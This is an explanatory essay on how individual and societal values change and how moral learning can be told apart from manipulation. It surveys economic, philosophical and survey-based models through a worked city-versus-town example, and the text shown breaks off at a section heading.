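# How Human Values Change over Time, and How to Tell Moral Progress from Manipulation

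## What a change of values is

A person's or a society's values change when they come to care about different things, or about the same things in different proportions. Much of this change is ordinary. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), a paper on how technology shapes what people want, gathers evidence that adolescents are unusually sensitive to novelty and the approval of their peers, that older adults increasingly put close relationships first, and that differences in values between generations track economic security. People welcome some changes in their values and regret others. A woman who gives up a prejudice will usually call it learning, but if she gives up her friends for a sect, her family may call it manipulation. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have studied how values change and what, if anything, makes one change better than another.

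### A worked example

Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev each compare two places to live, an open city and a gated town. The city scores 7 for freedom and 5 for safety, and the town scores 5 for freedom and 7 for safety. All four accept these scores throughout, so they never disagree or change their minds about the facts. To rate a place, each person multiplies its freedom score by the weight they give freedom and its safety score by the weight they give safety, then adds the results. At the start, all four weight freedom at 0.7 and safety at 0.3. A year later, all four weight freedom at 0.3 and safety at 0.7.

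| | Weight on freedom | Weight on safety | Open city | Gated town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.7 | 0.3 | 4.9 + 1.5 = 6.4 | 3.5 + 2.1 = 5.6 |
| A year later | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.1 + 3.5 = 5.6 | 1.5 + 4.9 = 6.4 |

Ana spent the year weighing evidence and talking with people who live differently from her. Ben read crime stories chosen for him by someone who profits from fear. Carla lived under a government that forbade free movement, and she stopped wanting to move freely. A stranger assaulted Dev.

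A *value state* is what a person or group cares about at one time, and how much weight each thing gets. A *value shift* is the difference between the value states at two times, whatever caused it. The four people have the same value shift, since for each of them the weight on freedom falls by 0.4 and the weight on safety rises by 0.4.

Most people would still say that Ana learned something and that Ben was manipulated. *Moral learning* is a value shift that comes from responding to good reasons, evidence or experience. *Manipulation* is influence that changes a person by bypassing or misusing their reasoning, though philosophers dispute the exact definition. Carla has an *adaptive preference*, one formed in response to having few or bad options. Dev's case is *trauma-driven change*, a value shift caused by an overwhelming harmful event. Nothing in the table supports these labels, which all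 come from the stories.

### Values, beliefs, tastes, moods and choices

The weights stand for values, which are easy to confuse with several other things that change in people. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a study of how conversations with language models affect people's priorities, treats values as the ideas that matter to people in how they live and that they use to tell good outcomes from bad. Psychologists measure values with tools such as the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which arranges them along two dimensions. One dimension runs from openness to change to conservation, and the trade-off between freedom and safety lies roughly along it.

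A change in beliefs can produce the same move from city to town without any change of values. Suppose Ben had kept his original weights but come to think that the city deserved a 2 for safety instead of a 5. The city's overall score would drop to 5.5, the town's would stay at 5.6, and Ben would move. A neighbour could not tell from the move whether his beliefs or his values had changed. Real crime stories would probably affect both his beliefs and his weights, which is one reason the example holds the scores fixed.

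Tastes are harder to distinguish from values. The logician Georg Henrik von Wright, whose work is surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025), compared someone who prefers claret to hock because claret is good for her health with someone who just likes it better. Liking claret, like caring about freedom, needs no further reason, but it usually has little effect on how a person wants to live. Values differ from tastes in how much of a person's life they affect and how important they are to that person, so for some people wine is a value.

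Moods and the effects of hunger or fatigue are temporary, so *Deflecting the Value Compass* distinguishes a person's underlying hierarchy of values, which usually changes over years, from the priorities active during a particular judgment. Those priorities change easily. The paper cites a review of 25 experiments that shifted people's reported priorities by small to medium amounts. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured how much moral judgments vary over days. They asked 404 people, in three to five sessions, which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and included the same six pairs in every session. People gave a different answer than before about 6 to 20 percent of the time, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. Anyone who measures values once a year therefore runs some risk of mistaking this short-term variation for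 a change of values. In the example, the new weights are assumed to be steady.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* distinguishes preferences, which are states of mind, from choices, which are actions. Economists have often equated the two because an outsider can observe choices, but *Preferences* objects that people also act from habit, tradition or moral commitment. People can also have preferences between things they will never get to choose between. While the law kept Carla where she was, for example, her address would have been the same whatever her weights, so it was no evidence of what she wanted, either before or after she stopped wanting to move.

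### Fundamental and derived preferences

A person holds a *derived preference* because they believe the option serves something else they want. A *fundamental preference* does not rest on another preference combined with a belief. Philosophers often call these extrinsic and intrinsic preferences. The preference for the city over the town is derived in all four cases, since it follows from the weights and the scores.

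Whether the weights themselves are fundamental is less clear. Ana may give more weight to safety because she learned how badly fear disrupts children's schooling, which she already cared about. Then part of her new weighting is derived, and her deeper concerns have not changed. The philosopher Richard Brandt gave the example of a rich man who dislikes luxury goods because he grew up poor. If he avoids them because he believes spending will ruin him, correcting the belief should end the aversion. But the aversion may have become a trait that no longer depends on the belief, and then he can agree that he is rich and still dislike luxury as much as before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case to question Brandt's hope that reflection can change fundamental preferences. The case also suggests a rough test, which is to remove the belief that seems to support a preference and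 see whether the preference goes too. If Ben relaxes once a friend shows him how unrepresentative his reading was, the new weight was at least partly derived. If he accepts the point and still wants the wall, the weight either was never derived from that belief or no longer depends on it.

The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that stable preferences, combined with changes in prices, income and information, could explain many apparent changes in taste, including addiction and fashion. If they were right about every case, the contrast between Ana and Ben would only be a matter of who had the better information. There are good reasons to doubt that the argument covers every case. Appetites vary with blood sugar, hormones and age, and people who fall in love seem to have done more than learn something. The idea of self-restraint also assumes that the motives a person is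 trying to curb can change. Dev is a clear counterexample, because he knew all along that assaults happen and he still gives the city a 5 for safety.

### Writing the change down

Let V(t) be a value state at time t, and V(t+1) the value state one step later. Let I(t) stand for the inputs in between, meaning whatever happens to the person that bears on the change: arguments, news stories, laws, injuries. A transition rule T turns the old state and the inputs into the new state:

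V(t+1) = T(V(t), I(t))

For each of the four people V(0) = (0.7, 0.3) and V(1) = (0.3, 0.7), with freedom written first. Only I(0) differs.

This leaves open what kind of object V is. The simplest option is a ranking, which would record that Ana put the city first and later put the town first. A ranking doesn't record how strong a preference is. With the scores in the example, the city wins whenever freedom has a weight above 0.5, so Ana's weight could fall from 0.7 to 0.51 without changing her ranking, and a further fall of 0.02 would reverse it. But a ranking can leave some pairs unranked, which is realistic, since many people could not say whether the loss of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda.

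A utility function gives each option a number. In its usual form, the numbers show only the order of the options, so 100 and 1 would do as well as 6.4 and 5.6. To make the sizes of the gaps meaningful, decision theorists have to bring in choices between gambles. An exact utility function also requires a complete and consistent ranking, so the person who cannot compare the pyramids with the panda does not have one. And numbers attached to whole options do not show why one option beats another. For example, the town ends up on top whether Ben changed his weights or changed his mind about crime.

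A weight vector, like the one in the example, includes the reasons that a ranking leaves out. It is a simple case of what logicians call a two-layer structure, in which priorities or valued properties in the lower layer generate the ranking in the upper one. Researchers can estimate such vectors from real choices. Keswani and colleagues described each kidney patient by eight features, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependent children, and used the 60 choices a participant made in a session to estimate how much each feature counted for that person. Weight vectors depend on several assumptions. The list of things to care about is fixed in advance, so the vector can't represent someone coming to value privacy for the first time. Adding up weighted scores also implies that enough safety can always make up for a loss of freedom, which a person who insists on some minimum of freedom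 would deny. A single pair of weights also can't represent the layers of preference that Kanwal and Tran describe, which range from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values, and which can conflict.

For a whole society, V can be a distribution, the share of people who hold each value state, but this doesn't track individuals. Imagine a district of 100 people in which 50 hold Ana's original weights and 50 hold the reverse. If they all switch, the distribution stays the same even though everyone's values have changed. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that people's core values take shape early in life, and that a society's values change as younger generations replace older ones. This process could shift the distribution without any adult's values changing. An average loses even more information, since the average weight on freedom in the example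 district is 0.5, which no resident holds.

Kanwal and Tran use a more detailed transition rule. The state at each step has separate entries for the outside world, the person's preferences and the person's beliefs, and the three develop together. The inputs include the action of another agent, in their case an AI system, and how that agent presents information and frames the options. The rule gives probabilities, so the same inputs can lead to different new states. Separate entries for beliefs and preferences allow the model to distinguish the two Bens. It is harder to tell them apart in practice, because an outsider has to infer both entries from what the person says and does.

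### Two questions

This leaves two questions. The first is how to represent the transition, which means deciding what V should contain, which inputs matter, and what form T takes for a person or for a society. The second is what could justify calling Ana's change learning and Ben's manipulation when the recorded shift is identical. The second question also arises for whole societies, where the term at issue is *moral progress*, a change in a society's values or practices that makes them morally better.

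A record of a person's values at different times does not show whether a change in them was justified. Keswani and colleagues measured change by summing the squared distances between a person's weights in consecutive sessions. In the example, with one measurement at each end of the year, their formula gives 0.32 for all four people. More frequent measurement would help a little. If Ana moved in four equal steps and Dev in a single jump, her total would be 0.08 and his 0.32. But this only separates gradual change from sudden change. It would not reliably identify manipulation, which can take months, while a good argument can change someone's values at once.

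The kidney study had the same problem with real people. Nearly half of the participants were in groups whose decisions relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired and taking shortcuts, or working out what they really thought. Keswani and colleagues would want to discount the change if it came from fatigue and respect it if it came from reflection. They concluded that choices alone, even over several sessions, do not show why a given person changed.

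Suppose the model does include the causes, and perfectly predicts the effects of Ana's conversations and Ben's crime stories. If we swapped the words "learning" and "manipulation" throughout the model, every prediction would stay the same, so predictive success can't be what makes the labels correct. Facts about deception surely matter, and manipulation may just be deception or something close to it. But Ana's acquaintances also chose what to tell her, and plenty of honest teachers are paid to change minds. We therefore need a further claim, about what good influence is like, to explain why selection and profit count against Ben's stories.

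People who have to classify real cases end up relying on claims of this kind. *Who's in Charge? (2026)*, a study of conversations between people and AI systems, includes a guide for deciding when such a conversation has distorted someone's values. A change does not count as distortion if the person reflects on the new view, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that it authentically represents what they value. It also does not count if the person's values changed because the conversation corrected a factual mistake. These criteria are sensible, and a trained reader could probably apply them, but "thoughtfully" and "authentically" are terms of approval as well as description, and the guide depends on the assumption that they mark the right boundary.

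Some philosophers have also long doubted that the boundary exists for fundamental preferences. On a view traced to David Hume, we can rationally criticise a preference only if it rests on a false belief or is inconsistent with the person's other preferences. All four people in the example accept the same scores and rank the two places consistently with their weights. A strict Humean who looked only at their final value states would therefore have no grounds to criticise Ben's or praise Ana's. One way to assess the change further is to ask about *meta-preferences*, a person's preferences about which preferences to have or how they may change. Ben might hate the thought of becoming someone whom crime stories could frighten into moving to a gated town. Whether that settles anything depends on which view we go by, that of the Ben who chose the city or the Ben who now lives in the gated town and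 may be glad of it.

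## Models of how one person's values change

### Fixed tastes

Under the simplest transition rule, a person's basic values don't change. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed that economists treat tastes as stable over time and much the same from one person to the next, and compared them to the Rocky Mountains. An economist who accepts this always looks for a cause other than a change in tastes. Stigler and Becker admitted that nobody could prove the thesis directly, and based their case on how much behaviour it could explain.

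Ben's move is an easy case, since he would leave the city even with his original weights if the crime stories lowered his estimate of its safety from 5 to anything below 2⅓, such as 2.

Stigler and Becker also took on cases that seemed less likely to fit their account. The economist Alfred Marshall had remarked that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to grow. On their account, the listener wants something they call music appreciation, and produces it from listening time and a stock of skill. Listening adds to the stock, so appreciation takes less time to produce and the listener consumes more of it, although the taste for it has not changed. Heroin use instead depletes the stock. Each dose makes future euphoria harder to produce, and if users are unwilling to accept much less euphoria, they take more heroin while getting less euphoria from it. Habits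 fit the same scheme. An older person may keep to old ways in a changing country because they have few years left to benefit from learning new ones.

They thought it "neither necessary nor useful" to suppose that advertisements change tastes. In their view, an advertisement leads people to believe, correctly or not, that a product will give them more of something they already want. By this account, if a developer of gated towns had chosen Ben's stories, the developer would have changed Ben's estimate of what each place offers but not his wish for safety.

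Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, accept some of these explanations. For example, people who gave up shoulder pads after the 1980s may have wanted social distinction all along, which shoulder pads no longer provided. But they argue that if preferences are states of the nervous system, it would be surprising if heroin, which interferes with that system, changed no basic preference. They make the same point about brain damage, pregnancy and growing up. They also reject the claim that a theory with fixed tastes is more general, since a model in which tastes can change includes fixed tastes as a special case. Assuming fixed tastes is still simpler, but that advantage shrinks each time the economist has to add a hidden good such as euphoria.

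### Bradley's three models

In *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (2009), the philosopher Richard Bradley examined Becker's thesis by comparing models that let progressively more of a person's mind change. The models differ in whether information, prior beliefs and fundamental desires can change. Bradley uses Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which describes a state of mind with two functions. The probability p(X) is how strongly the person believes X, and the desirability v(X) is how welcome the news of X would be. After the change, q and w replace p and v. Bradley worked out the formulas in *The kinematics of belief and desire* (2007).

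Suppose Ben is unsure how safe the city is. It is either calm, with a safety score of 6, or dangerous, with a score of 2, and he thinks calm is 75 percent likely. His average estimate is then still 5. With his original weights, he values a calm city at 6.7 and a dangerous one at 5.5, which still averages 6.4. He values the town at 5.6 either way.

*Classical conditioning* covers the case in which Ben learns for certain that some proposition A is true. His new attitudes are his old ones on the supposition that A:

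q(X) = p(X | A)

w(X) = v(X and A) − v(A)

The second formula sets the desirability of a certainty at zero, because a certainty is no news. Subtracting v(A) removes the value of the news itself, which is the same whichever place Ben is considering. In Bradley's example, a dinner guest prefers to bring white wine if the hosts are serving fish and red if they are serving meat. The guest phones to find out which it is and acts on the preference they already had. Only information changes in this model, while prior beliefs and fundamental desires stay fixed. If Ben learns that the city is dangerous, its desirability falls to 5.5, below the town's 5.6, and he moves.

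Crime stories rarely make anyone certain. *Jeffrey conditioning* uses a partition, a list of possibilities A₁, A₂ and so on, exactly one of which is true. Experience changes their probabilities from p(Aᵢ) to q(Aᵢ), and the other attitudes follow:

q(X) = Σ p(X | Aᵢ) · q(Aᵢ)

w(X) = Σ v(X and Aᵢ) · q(Aᵢ | X) − k

The constant k measures how much better or worse the world has turned out than the person expected. It is the same for every option, so it never affects a ranking. If the stories raise Ben's probability of a dangerous city from 0.25 to 0.6, the city is worth 5.98 and he stays. He leaves once the probability passes about 0.92. At 0.95, for example, the city is worth 5.56. In this model, both information and prior beliefs can change, but fundamental desires are still fixed.

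*Generalised conditioning* lets all three change. The rule for beliefs is the same, and the rule for desires gains a term:

w(X) = Σ [v(X and Aᵢ) + w(Aᵢ) − v(Aᵢ)] · q(Aᵢ | X)

The difference w(Aᵢ) − v(Aᵢ) is the change in how much the person wants Aᵢ itself. Ben could live in a calm city, a dangerous city or the town. If his weights have become 0.3 and 0.7, the calm city is now worth 6.3, the dangerous city 3.5 and the town 6.4. His probabilities that the city is calm or dangerous are still 0.75 and 0.25, so living in the city is worth 0.75 × 6.3 + 0.25 × 3.5 = 5.6 overall, as in the original table.

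| Model | What may change | What stays fixed | City against town for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical conditioning | Information | Prior beliefs, fundamental desires | 5.5 to 5.6 once he is certain of danger |
| Jeffrey conditioning | Information, prior beliefs | Fundamental desires | 5.56 to 5.6 at a 95 percent chance of danger |
| Generalised conditioning | Information, prior beliefs, fundamental desires | Attitudes conditional on each possibility in the partition | 5.6 to 6.4 with new weights |

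We could tell the two Bens apart by asking each where he would live if he knew the city was calm. The Ben who only changed his beliefs would still prefer the city, by 6.7 to 5.6, while the Ben whose weights changed would prefer the town even then, by 6.4 to 6.3. His answer could be wrong or dishonest, but it would give some evidence of whether his weights changed, which his choice of address does not.

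The last row of the table also shows why the partition needed three possibilities. Generalised conditioning requires that what a person wants *given* each possibility stays the same, a condition Bradley calls rigidity. If the only possibilities were "calm" and "dangerous", rigidity would fail, because Ben's preference given a calm city has reversed. Bradley notes that rigidity can also fail when the way a person learns something has effects of its own. Someone who discovers a poisonous snake in the house by standing on it may also change attitudes that the snake's presence gave them no reason to change. The assault could have changed Dev's attitudes in the same way.

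Bradley thinks Becker's thesis that tastes stay fixed has no general advantage. An economist can nearly always keep tastes fixed by inventing hidden changes of belief, but in a passage that Strohmaier and Messerli quote, Bradley replies that these inventions "may well be as ad hoc as the assumptions about taste changes" they replace. The evidence may support them no better. Fixed tastes are therefore a reasonable first hypothesis about Ben, to be dropped if defending it requires too many invented changes of belief.

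### Fitting a change into everything else

All three of Bradley's models start from a change that has already happened in a person's attitudes and work out what else changes as a result. The third formula, for example, doesn't explain why Ben came to want the town more. Strohmaier and Messerli group these models with a logical approach developed by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, which uses rankings without numbers.

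Suppose Ben ranks the city above a village and the village above the town, and then comes to prefer the town to the city. If he wants a consistent ranking without ties, he has to change at least one more comparison. He can lift the town above the other two or drop the city below them. Either way he changes two of the three comparisons, while reversing the whole ranking would change all three. Hansson's rule selects the smallest change. When two changes are equally small, the choice depends on which options the experience has "loosened", so if Ben's stories were about the city, the city drops.

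The arguments for such conservatism are that rethinking takes effort, a person may have worked hard to reach their preferences, and long-term plans depend on some stability. In *Preference change and conservatism*, Grüne-Yanoff (2013) used a conservative principle to criticise Bradley's model, particularly its treatment of similarity and incomplete preferences. He warned that the model may produce misleading advice even with a measure of similarity added.

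Generalised conditioning by itself also does not cover someone who forms a view for the first time or becomes aware of something new. Bradley handles the first case by treating an undecided person as a group of "avatars" who disagree, some of whom drop out when the person decides. For new awareness, he requires the person to keep their old attitudes, conditional on the possibilities they were already aware of. If Ana thinks about privacy for the first time, this requirement preserves how she compares freedom with safety, but it leaves open how much she should care about privacy.

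### Salient properties

Dietrich and List (2012), in *Where do preferences come from?*, tried to supply the missing source of preference change. They doubted that it could always be new information, for three reasons. A person who learns by the usual rules of probability can only shift belief among possibilities they had already considered. Learning also rules out possibilities permanently, so it is hard to use it to explain why someone switches back and forth between two preferences. And a man fighting alcoholism may stay out of a bar because he expects the sight of wine to reverse his preference against drinking. If his preferences over everything that could happen were stable, he would have no such reversal to guard against.

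Their model begins with *properties*, features that an option either has or lacks. At any time only some properties are salient, meaning that they motivate the person. The set of salient properties is the person's *motivational state*, M. A *weighing relation* ranks combinations of properties. In state M, a person likes option x at least as much as option y exactly when x's salient properties rank at least as high as y's.

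Dietrich and List illustrate this with four cakes, which differ in whether they are sweet and whether they are healthy. The weighing relation puts sweet and healthy together first, then healthy alone, then sweet alone, then neither. With two properties there are four possible motivational states, and the one weighing relation produces a different ranking in each:

| What is salient | Resulting preferences |
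|---|---|
| Sweetness and health | Sweet and healthy > not sweet but healthy > sweet but unhealthy > neither |
| Sweetness only | The two sweet cakes tie, and both beat the two that are not sweet, which also tie |
| Health only | The two healthy cakes tie, and both beat the two unhealthy ones, which also tie |
| Nothing | All four tie |

When only sweetness is salient, the person prefers the sweet, unhealthy cake to the healthy one that is not sweet, because only the first has a salient property. When only health is salient, the preference reverses. When both are salient, the person prefers the healthy cake, because the weighing relation ranks health alone above sweetness alone. Someone could go through all three states without learning anything new about cake. Dietrich and List give the similar example of a person who used to care whether food tasted rich and, after suffering from gallstones,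 cares only whether it is healthy.

The model has two axioms. The first is that a person is indifferent between options with the same salient properties. The second is that when a new property becomes salient, the person's preference between two options that both lack it does not change. In the cake example, when health joins sweetness as a salient property, the person still prefers the sweet, unhealthy cake to the cake that is neither sweet nor healthy. The preference between the sweet, unhealthy cake and the healthy one can reverse, because the healthy one has the new property. Dietrich and List proved that a person's preferences satisfy both axioms exactly when a single weighing relation can generate them all. The proof assumes that if two motivational states are possible for a person, the state containing only what they have in common is also possible.

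Ben fits the model well. Suppose the city offers free movement, the town offers safety, and his weighing relation ranks free movement above safety. He chooses the city as long as both properties are salient. After a year of crime stories, only safety is salient, so he chooses the town. The model implies that he would choose the city again if a friend made free movement salient, because his weighing relation never changed.

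Ana's change is harder to fit into the model. After a year of careful thought, she probably still has both freedom and safety in view but has changed her mind about which matters more. If M and the weighing relation stay the same, the model cannot produce a new preference. It could if another property had become salient to her, such as whether children can get to school without fear. But then the modeller is adding properties to keep the weighing relation stable, much as Stigler and Becker added euphoria to keep tastes stable. Dietrich and List anticipated the worry that such a model could explain anything, and replied that it becomes testable once someone commits to a hypothesis about its parts. For instance, if at most three properties can be salient at once, a person's ranking can have no more than eight levels.

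The model does not explain where the weighing relation comes from or why a property becomes salient. Dietrich and List leave the second question to psychology. Salience might depend on attention, emotion, awareness or a better understanding of what something is like. These differences matter a great deal for distinguishing learning from manipulation, but the model represents them all as the same change in M.

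Strohmaier and Messerli add that the model does not cover people who start with no preference between two options and then form one. Dietrich and List assume complete rankings in their main results, but say their approach does not exclude incomplete ones.

### What makes a preference fundamental

A model in which fundamental preferences change needs a way to identify them. Strohmaier and Messerli propose identifying them by how a person's mental states depend on one another. A preference, combined with beliefs, can produce another preference and also justify it. For example, wanting to win the lottery and knowing which ticket will win can produce and justify a preference for that ticket. A fundamental preference is neither produced nor justified by another. People can differ in which of their preferences are fundamental. A believer might obey God because they want to do good, or the reverse.

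Some philosophers doubt that any preference is fundamental in this sense, since even a liking for chocolate ice cream depends on circumstances. Strohmaier and Messerli reply that if every preference rested on another, the chain would be either endless or circular. A brain could not store an endless chain, and they liken a circular one to circular reasoning. Their objection to circles is weaker because, as they acknowledge, some philosophers accept such circles.

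Strohmaier and Messerli's definition allows information to change a fundamental preference. They describe an outgoing person who loses interest in socializing after a letter reports the death of a loved one. The news caused the change but didn't justify it, because it gave the person no reason to think that socializing now serves some deeper purpose less well. This is a serious problem for the view that every change following news is a change in derived preferences. They concede that the available models may still describe some changes poorly, including those caused by drugs or pregnancy.

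### A taxonomy of values

The models so far assume that "freedom" and "safety" keep their meanings. Osman and d'Inverno (2024) dropped that assumption in *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning*. A computer cannot check whether something is "fair", so to represent values in a form software could use, they arranged them in a taxonomy with abstract ideas at the top and checkable properties at the bottom. Each item can have a number for its importance, which in their examples ranges from −1 (complete opposition) to 1 (greatest importance).

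Osman and d'Inverno illustrate the taxonomy with an app for a community whose members help one another. Fairness there might mean that nobody asks for more help than they offer. A second community might then adopt the app to support older people, who mostly need help and seldom volunteer. That rule would not suit them, and fairness would instead mean that volunteers share the work evenly. Both communities value fairness, and may value it equally. Osman and d'Inverno hold that a value's meaning and importance both vary with context and over time. They report that firefighters in Costa Rica had very different values from firefighters in Catalonia.

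They also require the numbers to be coherent, so the importance of a general value has to be an average of the importance of the items under it. Suppose Ben's concern for safety covers burglary, with an importance of 0.2, and road accidents, with 0.4. Safety as a whole then has an importance of 0.3. If the crime stories raise the importance of burglary to 1 and road accidents stay at 0.4, safety rises to 0.7. A pair of weights would show only the rise in safety, while the taxonomy also shows that Ben's concern about road accidents has not changed.

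What a person means by a value can change while its weight stays the same. Ben might still give freedom a weight of 0.7 but come to mean freedom from fear, and the gated town could then win because it offers that kind of freedom. The taxonomy would show this as a new property under an old label, but it would not explain how the property got there. In Osman and d'Inverno's model, people supply such properties or software learns them from behaviour.

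### Whether a model can mark a change as better or worse

Fixed tastes provide a constant standard for judging outcomes. Stigler and Becker could claim that someone who takes heroin after correctly foreseeing the consequences is better off than if others had prevented it, because the person's tastes are the same before and after. An economist who accepts that tastes are fixed can also criticise Ben for moving if the city was never dangerous, because he acted on a false belief. But if his weights really changed, there is no constant standard. The move left him 0.8 points worse off by his old weights and 0.8 points better off by his new ones. Choosing between the two standards is a separate problem, and so is deciding in advance whether to undergo such a change.

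Bradley's models set standards of consistency. A standard argument for conditioning is that anyone who plans to revise beliefs by another rule will accept a series of bets that each look fair but together guarantee a loss. Philosophers disagree about how much this argument establishes, and it has no bearing on whether freedom deserves more weight than safety. Generalised conditioning is also reversible, provided no possibility has dropped to a probability of zero. The formula that takes Ben from the city to the town will also take him back, so it cannot show that either change is an improvement. If the partition is fine enough, almost any consistent set of new desires will satisfy the formula. Bradley regards changing one's preferences as making up one's mind, which is a matter of judgement, and the formulas do not measure how good that judgement was.

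Conservatism gives a reason to object to changes that are larger than necessary. It might count against someone who revises their whole way of life after reading about one burglary. It cannot distinguish between the four people in the running example, because their shifts are all the same size.

Dietrich and List go further and explicitly allow for moral standards. They illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate they get 2 each, and if both defect they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. A player who pays attention only to their own payoff does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Suppose another player differs only in paying attention to both payoffs, and ranks outcomes by the total. This player always cooperates, because cooperating yields a total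 of 4 rather than 3 if the other player cooperates, and 3 rather than 2 if the other defects.

Many people would call a change from the first player to the second an improvement. To express that judgment in the model, one has to add a list of the properties people *ought* to attend to in a given situation, or a restriction on how they may weigh them, and compare the person's actual state with it. A theory of self-interest would supply one list and utilitarianism another, and the model can use either. The comparison depends only on the state a person ends up in, so if Ana and Ben finished the year with the same salient properties and the same weighing relation, they would be rated the same.

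Osman and d'Inverno's coherence rule can likewise detect a fault in a value state, for example when someone rates safety at 0.9 and everything under it near zero. Their measure of alignment evaluates behaviour against a set of values that people have already agreed on, but does not evaluate the set itself.

Strohmaier and Messerli's account comes closest to a test of the change itself, because it compares what produced a preference with what justifies it. They imagine someone whose preference for David Bowie over the Bee Gees produces a preference for studying mathematics over sociology, with no information to connect the two, and call this a local breakdown of rational agency. It would be the same kind of breakdown if fear of burglars had made Ben dislike the city's theatres. But the test requires a deeper preference that could have justified the new one. A fundamental preference has none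 by definition, so if the year's reading changed what Ben fundamentally wants, the test cannot be used to fault the result.

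## Models of how a society's values change

### Replacement and persuasion

In the simplest case, each member of a society is either for or against some norm, and the share in favour, q, describes the whole society. That share can change through *persuasion*, meaning members change their minds for whatever reason, or through *replacement*, meaning the people who join the society hold different values from those who leave.

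Suppose 400 of a town's 1,000 residents accept the norm that people should be free to live wherever they like. Over some years, 250 residents die or move away, and 250 others grow up or move in. Of those who leave, 50 accepted the norm, and 150 of those who replace them do. The other 350 supporters stay, so the town now has 500. Support has risen from 40 to 50 percent, although nobody has changed their mind.

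A second town also starts with 400 supporters among 1,000 residents, but nobody enters or leaves. There, 150 people come to accept the norm and 50 give it up. That is a net gain of 100, or one convert for every ten residents, and support again reaches 50 percent. Ordinary opinion polls would give identical results in the two towns. Most real populations combine the two processes:

change in q = r(e − d) + (1 − r)c

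Here r is the fraction of the population replaced, e and d are the levels of support among people entering and leaving, and c is the net fraction of stayers who convert. In the first town, replacement contributes 0.25 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.10 and persuasion contributes nothing. In the second, r is zero and c is 0.10.

Asking what changed people's minds in the first town would be a mistake. If anyone there learned something or was manipulated, it was probably the newcomers, before they were counted. To tell whether people changed their minds or newcomers changed the population, researchers need panel surveys, which ask the same people the same questions several times.

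### What panel surveys show

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compared two models of how a person's answer to a question develops:

Active updating: y(t) = y(t−1) + ν(t)

Settled dispositions: y(t) = U + ν(t)

The person's answer at time t is y(t), and ν(t) is whatever influences them at that moment. Under active updating, the influence becomes part of the starting point for the next answer. Under settled dispositions, the person has a fixed tendency U, and the influence wears off.

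Their data came from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Between 2006 and 2014 it ran three panels, each of which interviewed people three times over four years. For each of 183 attitudes and behaviours, Kiley and Vaisey predicted the third answer from the first two:

E(y₃) = α + φβy₂ + (1 − φ)βy₁

The constant α is an intercept, β measures how well the earlier answers predict the third, and φ is the share of the weight given to the second answer. If people have settled dispositions, their first and second answers predict the third equally well, and φ is 0.5. If they change and stay changed, the second answer is the better predictor, and φ moves towards 1.

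Most estimates of φ fell between 0.5 and 0.6, and 75 of the items, about 40 percent, showed no evidence of updating. Kiley and Vaisey give the example of a question about whether a woman pregnant from rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If these changes were all temporary or mistaken, about 129 people should have repeated the new answer in the third interview. Instead, 147 did, and Kiley and Vaisey treat the surplus of 18, less than 1 percent of the sample, as the evidence of lasting change. This is probably an undercount, because some lasting converts would be among the 129. If lasting converts always repeat the new answer and the others do so half the time, there were about 37 lasting converts, still under 2 percent of the sample.

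By Kiley and Vaisey's count, most items showed lasting change in less than 1 percent of people, and none in more than 5 percent. Some of the items that scored highest for updating had little to do with values. Confidence in the executive branch, for example, showed strong updating only in the panel during which the president changed. But all six questions about gay rights showed updating. Support for gay marriage and for legal marijuana both rose in these years. The panels suggest that many people changed their minds about gay marriage, while support for legal marijuana rose mainly because younger generations replaced older ones. On a few questions, including political ideology and whether most people can be trusted, the updating came entirely from people aged 30 or younger.

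The method has two weaknesses. Errors in recording opinions look like temporary changes, so they push φ towards 0.5. And if everyone moves the same distance in the same direction, the movement changes the intercept α but not φ, so the test could miss a change that persuasion caused across a whole society.

Vaisey and Kiley repeated the analysis in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (2021), with a method that uses all three of each person's answers and can allow for shifts in the average. They analysed each panel separately, giving 536 cases. The settled-dispositions model fitted better in 71 percent of cases and the active-updating model in 16 percent, and the rest were inconclusive. The only items for which active updating fitted better in all three panels were reading a newspaper, having a gun at home and going to bars.

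Four years may be too short to detect change in individuals. *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course* (Lersch 2023) used six long-running panels. A model in which each person's answers follow their own straight line over time fit better on 297 of 428 items, while a model of settled dispositions fit better on 112. The changes were small, averaging about 0.07 standard deviations per decade. If opinions follow a bell curve, raising support from 40 to 50 percent requires an average shift of about 0.25 standard deviations. At Lersch's rate, that would take more than three decades, even if everyone moved in the same direction.

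Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues argued in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* that the dispute had focused too much on whether adults change and too little on how much. They divided the systematic variation in answers to 609 survey questions from five countries into lasting differences between people and change within people. Change within people made up a median of 9.4 percent of this variation, and no more than 26 percent for any question. The share was lowest for questions about religious identification, gender roles and civil liberties, which are closer to values than most of the other questions.

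These percentages measure how much adult change contributes to differences between people, not how much it contributes to a social trend. If everyone moved 0.25 standard deviations in the same direction during a panel, support could rise by ten points, but the movement would account for only about 1 percent of the systematic variation. Given the panel results, replacement is still a sensible first guess for most slow changes in values, but persuasion is a serious candidate for a fast change on a prominent issue, such as gay marriage.

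### Where newcomers get their values

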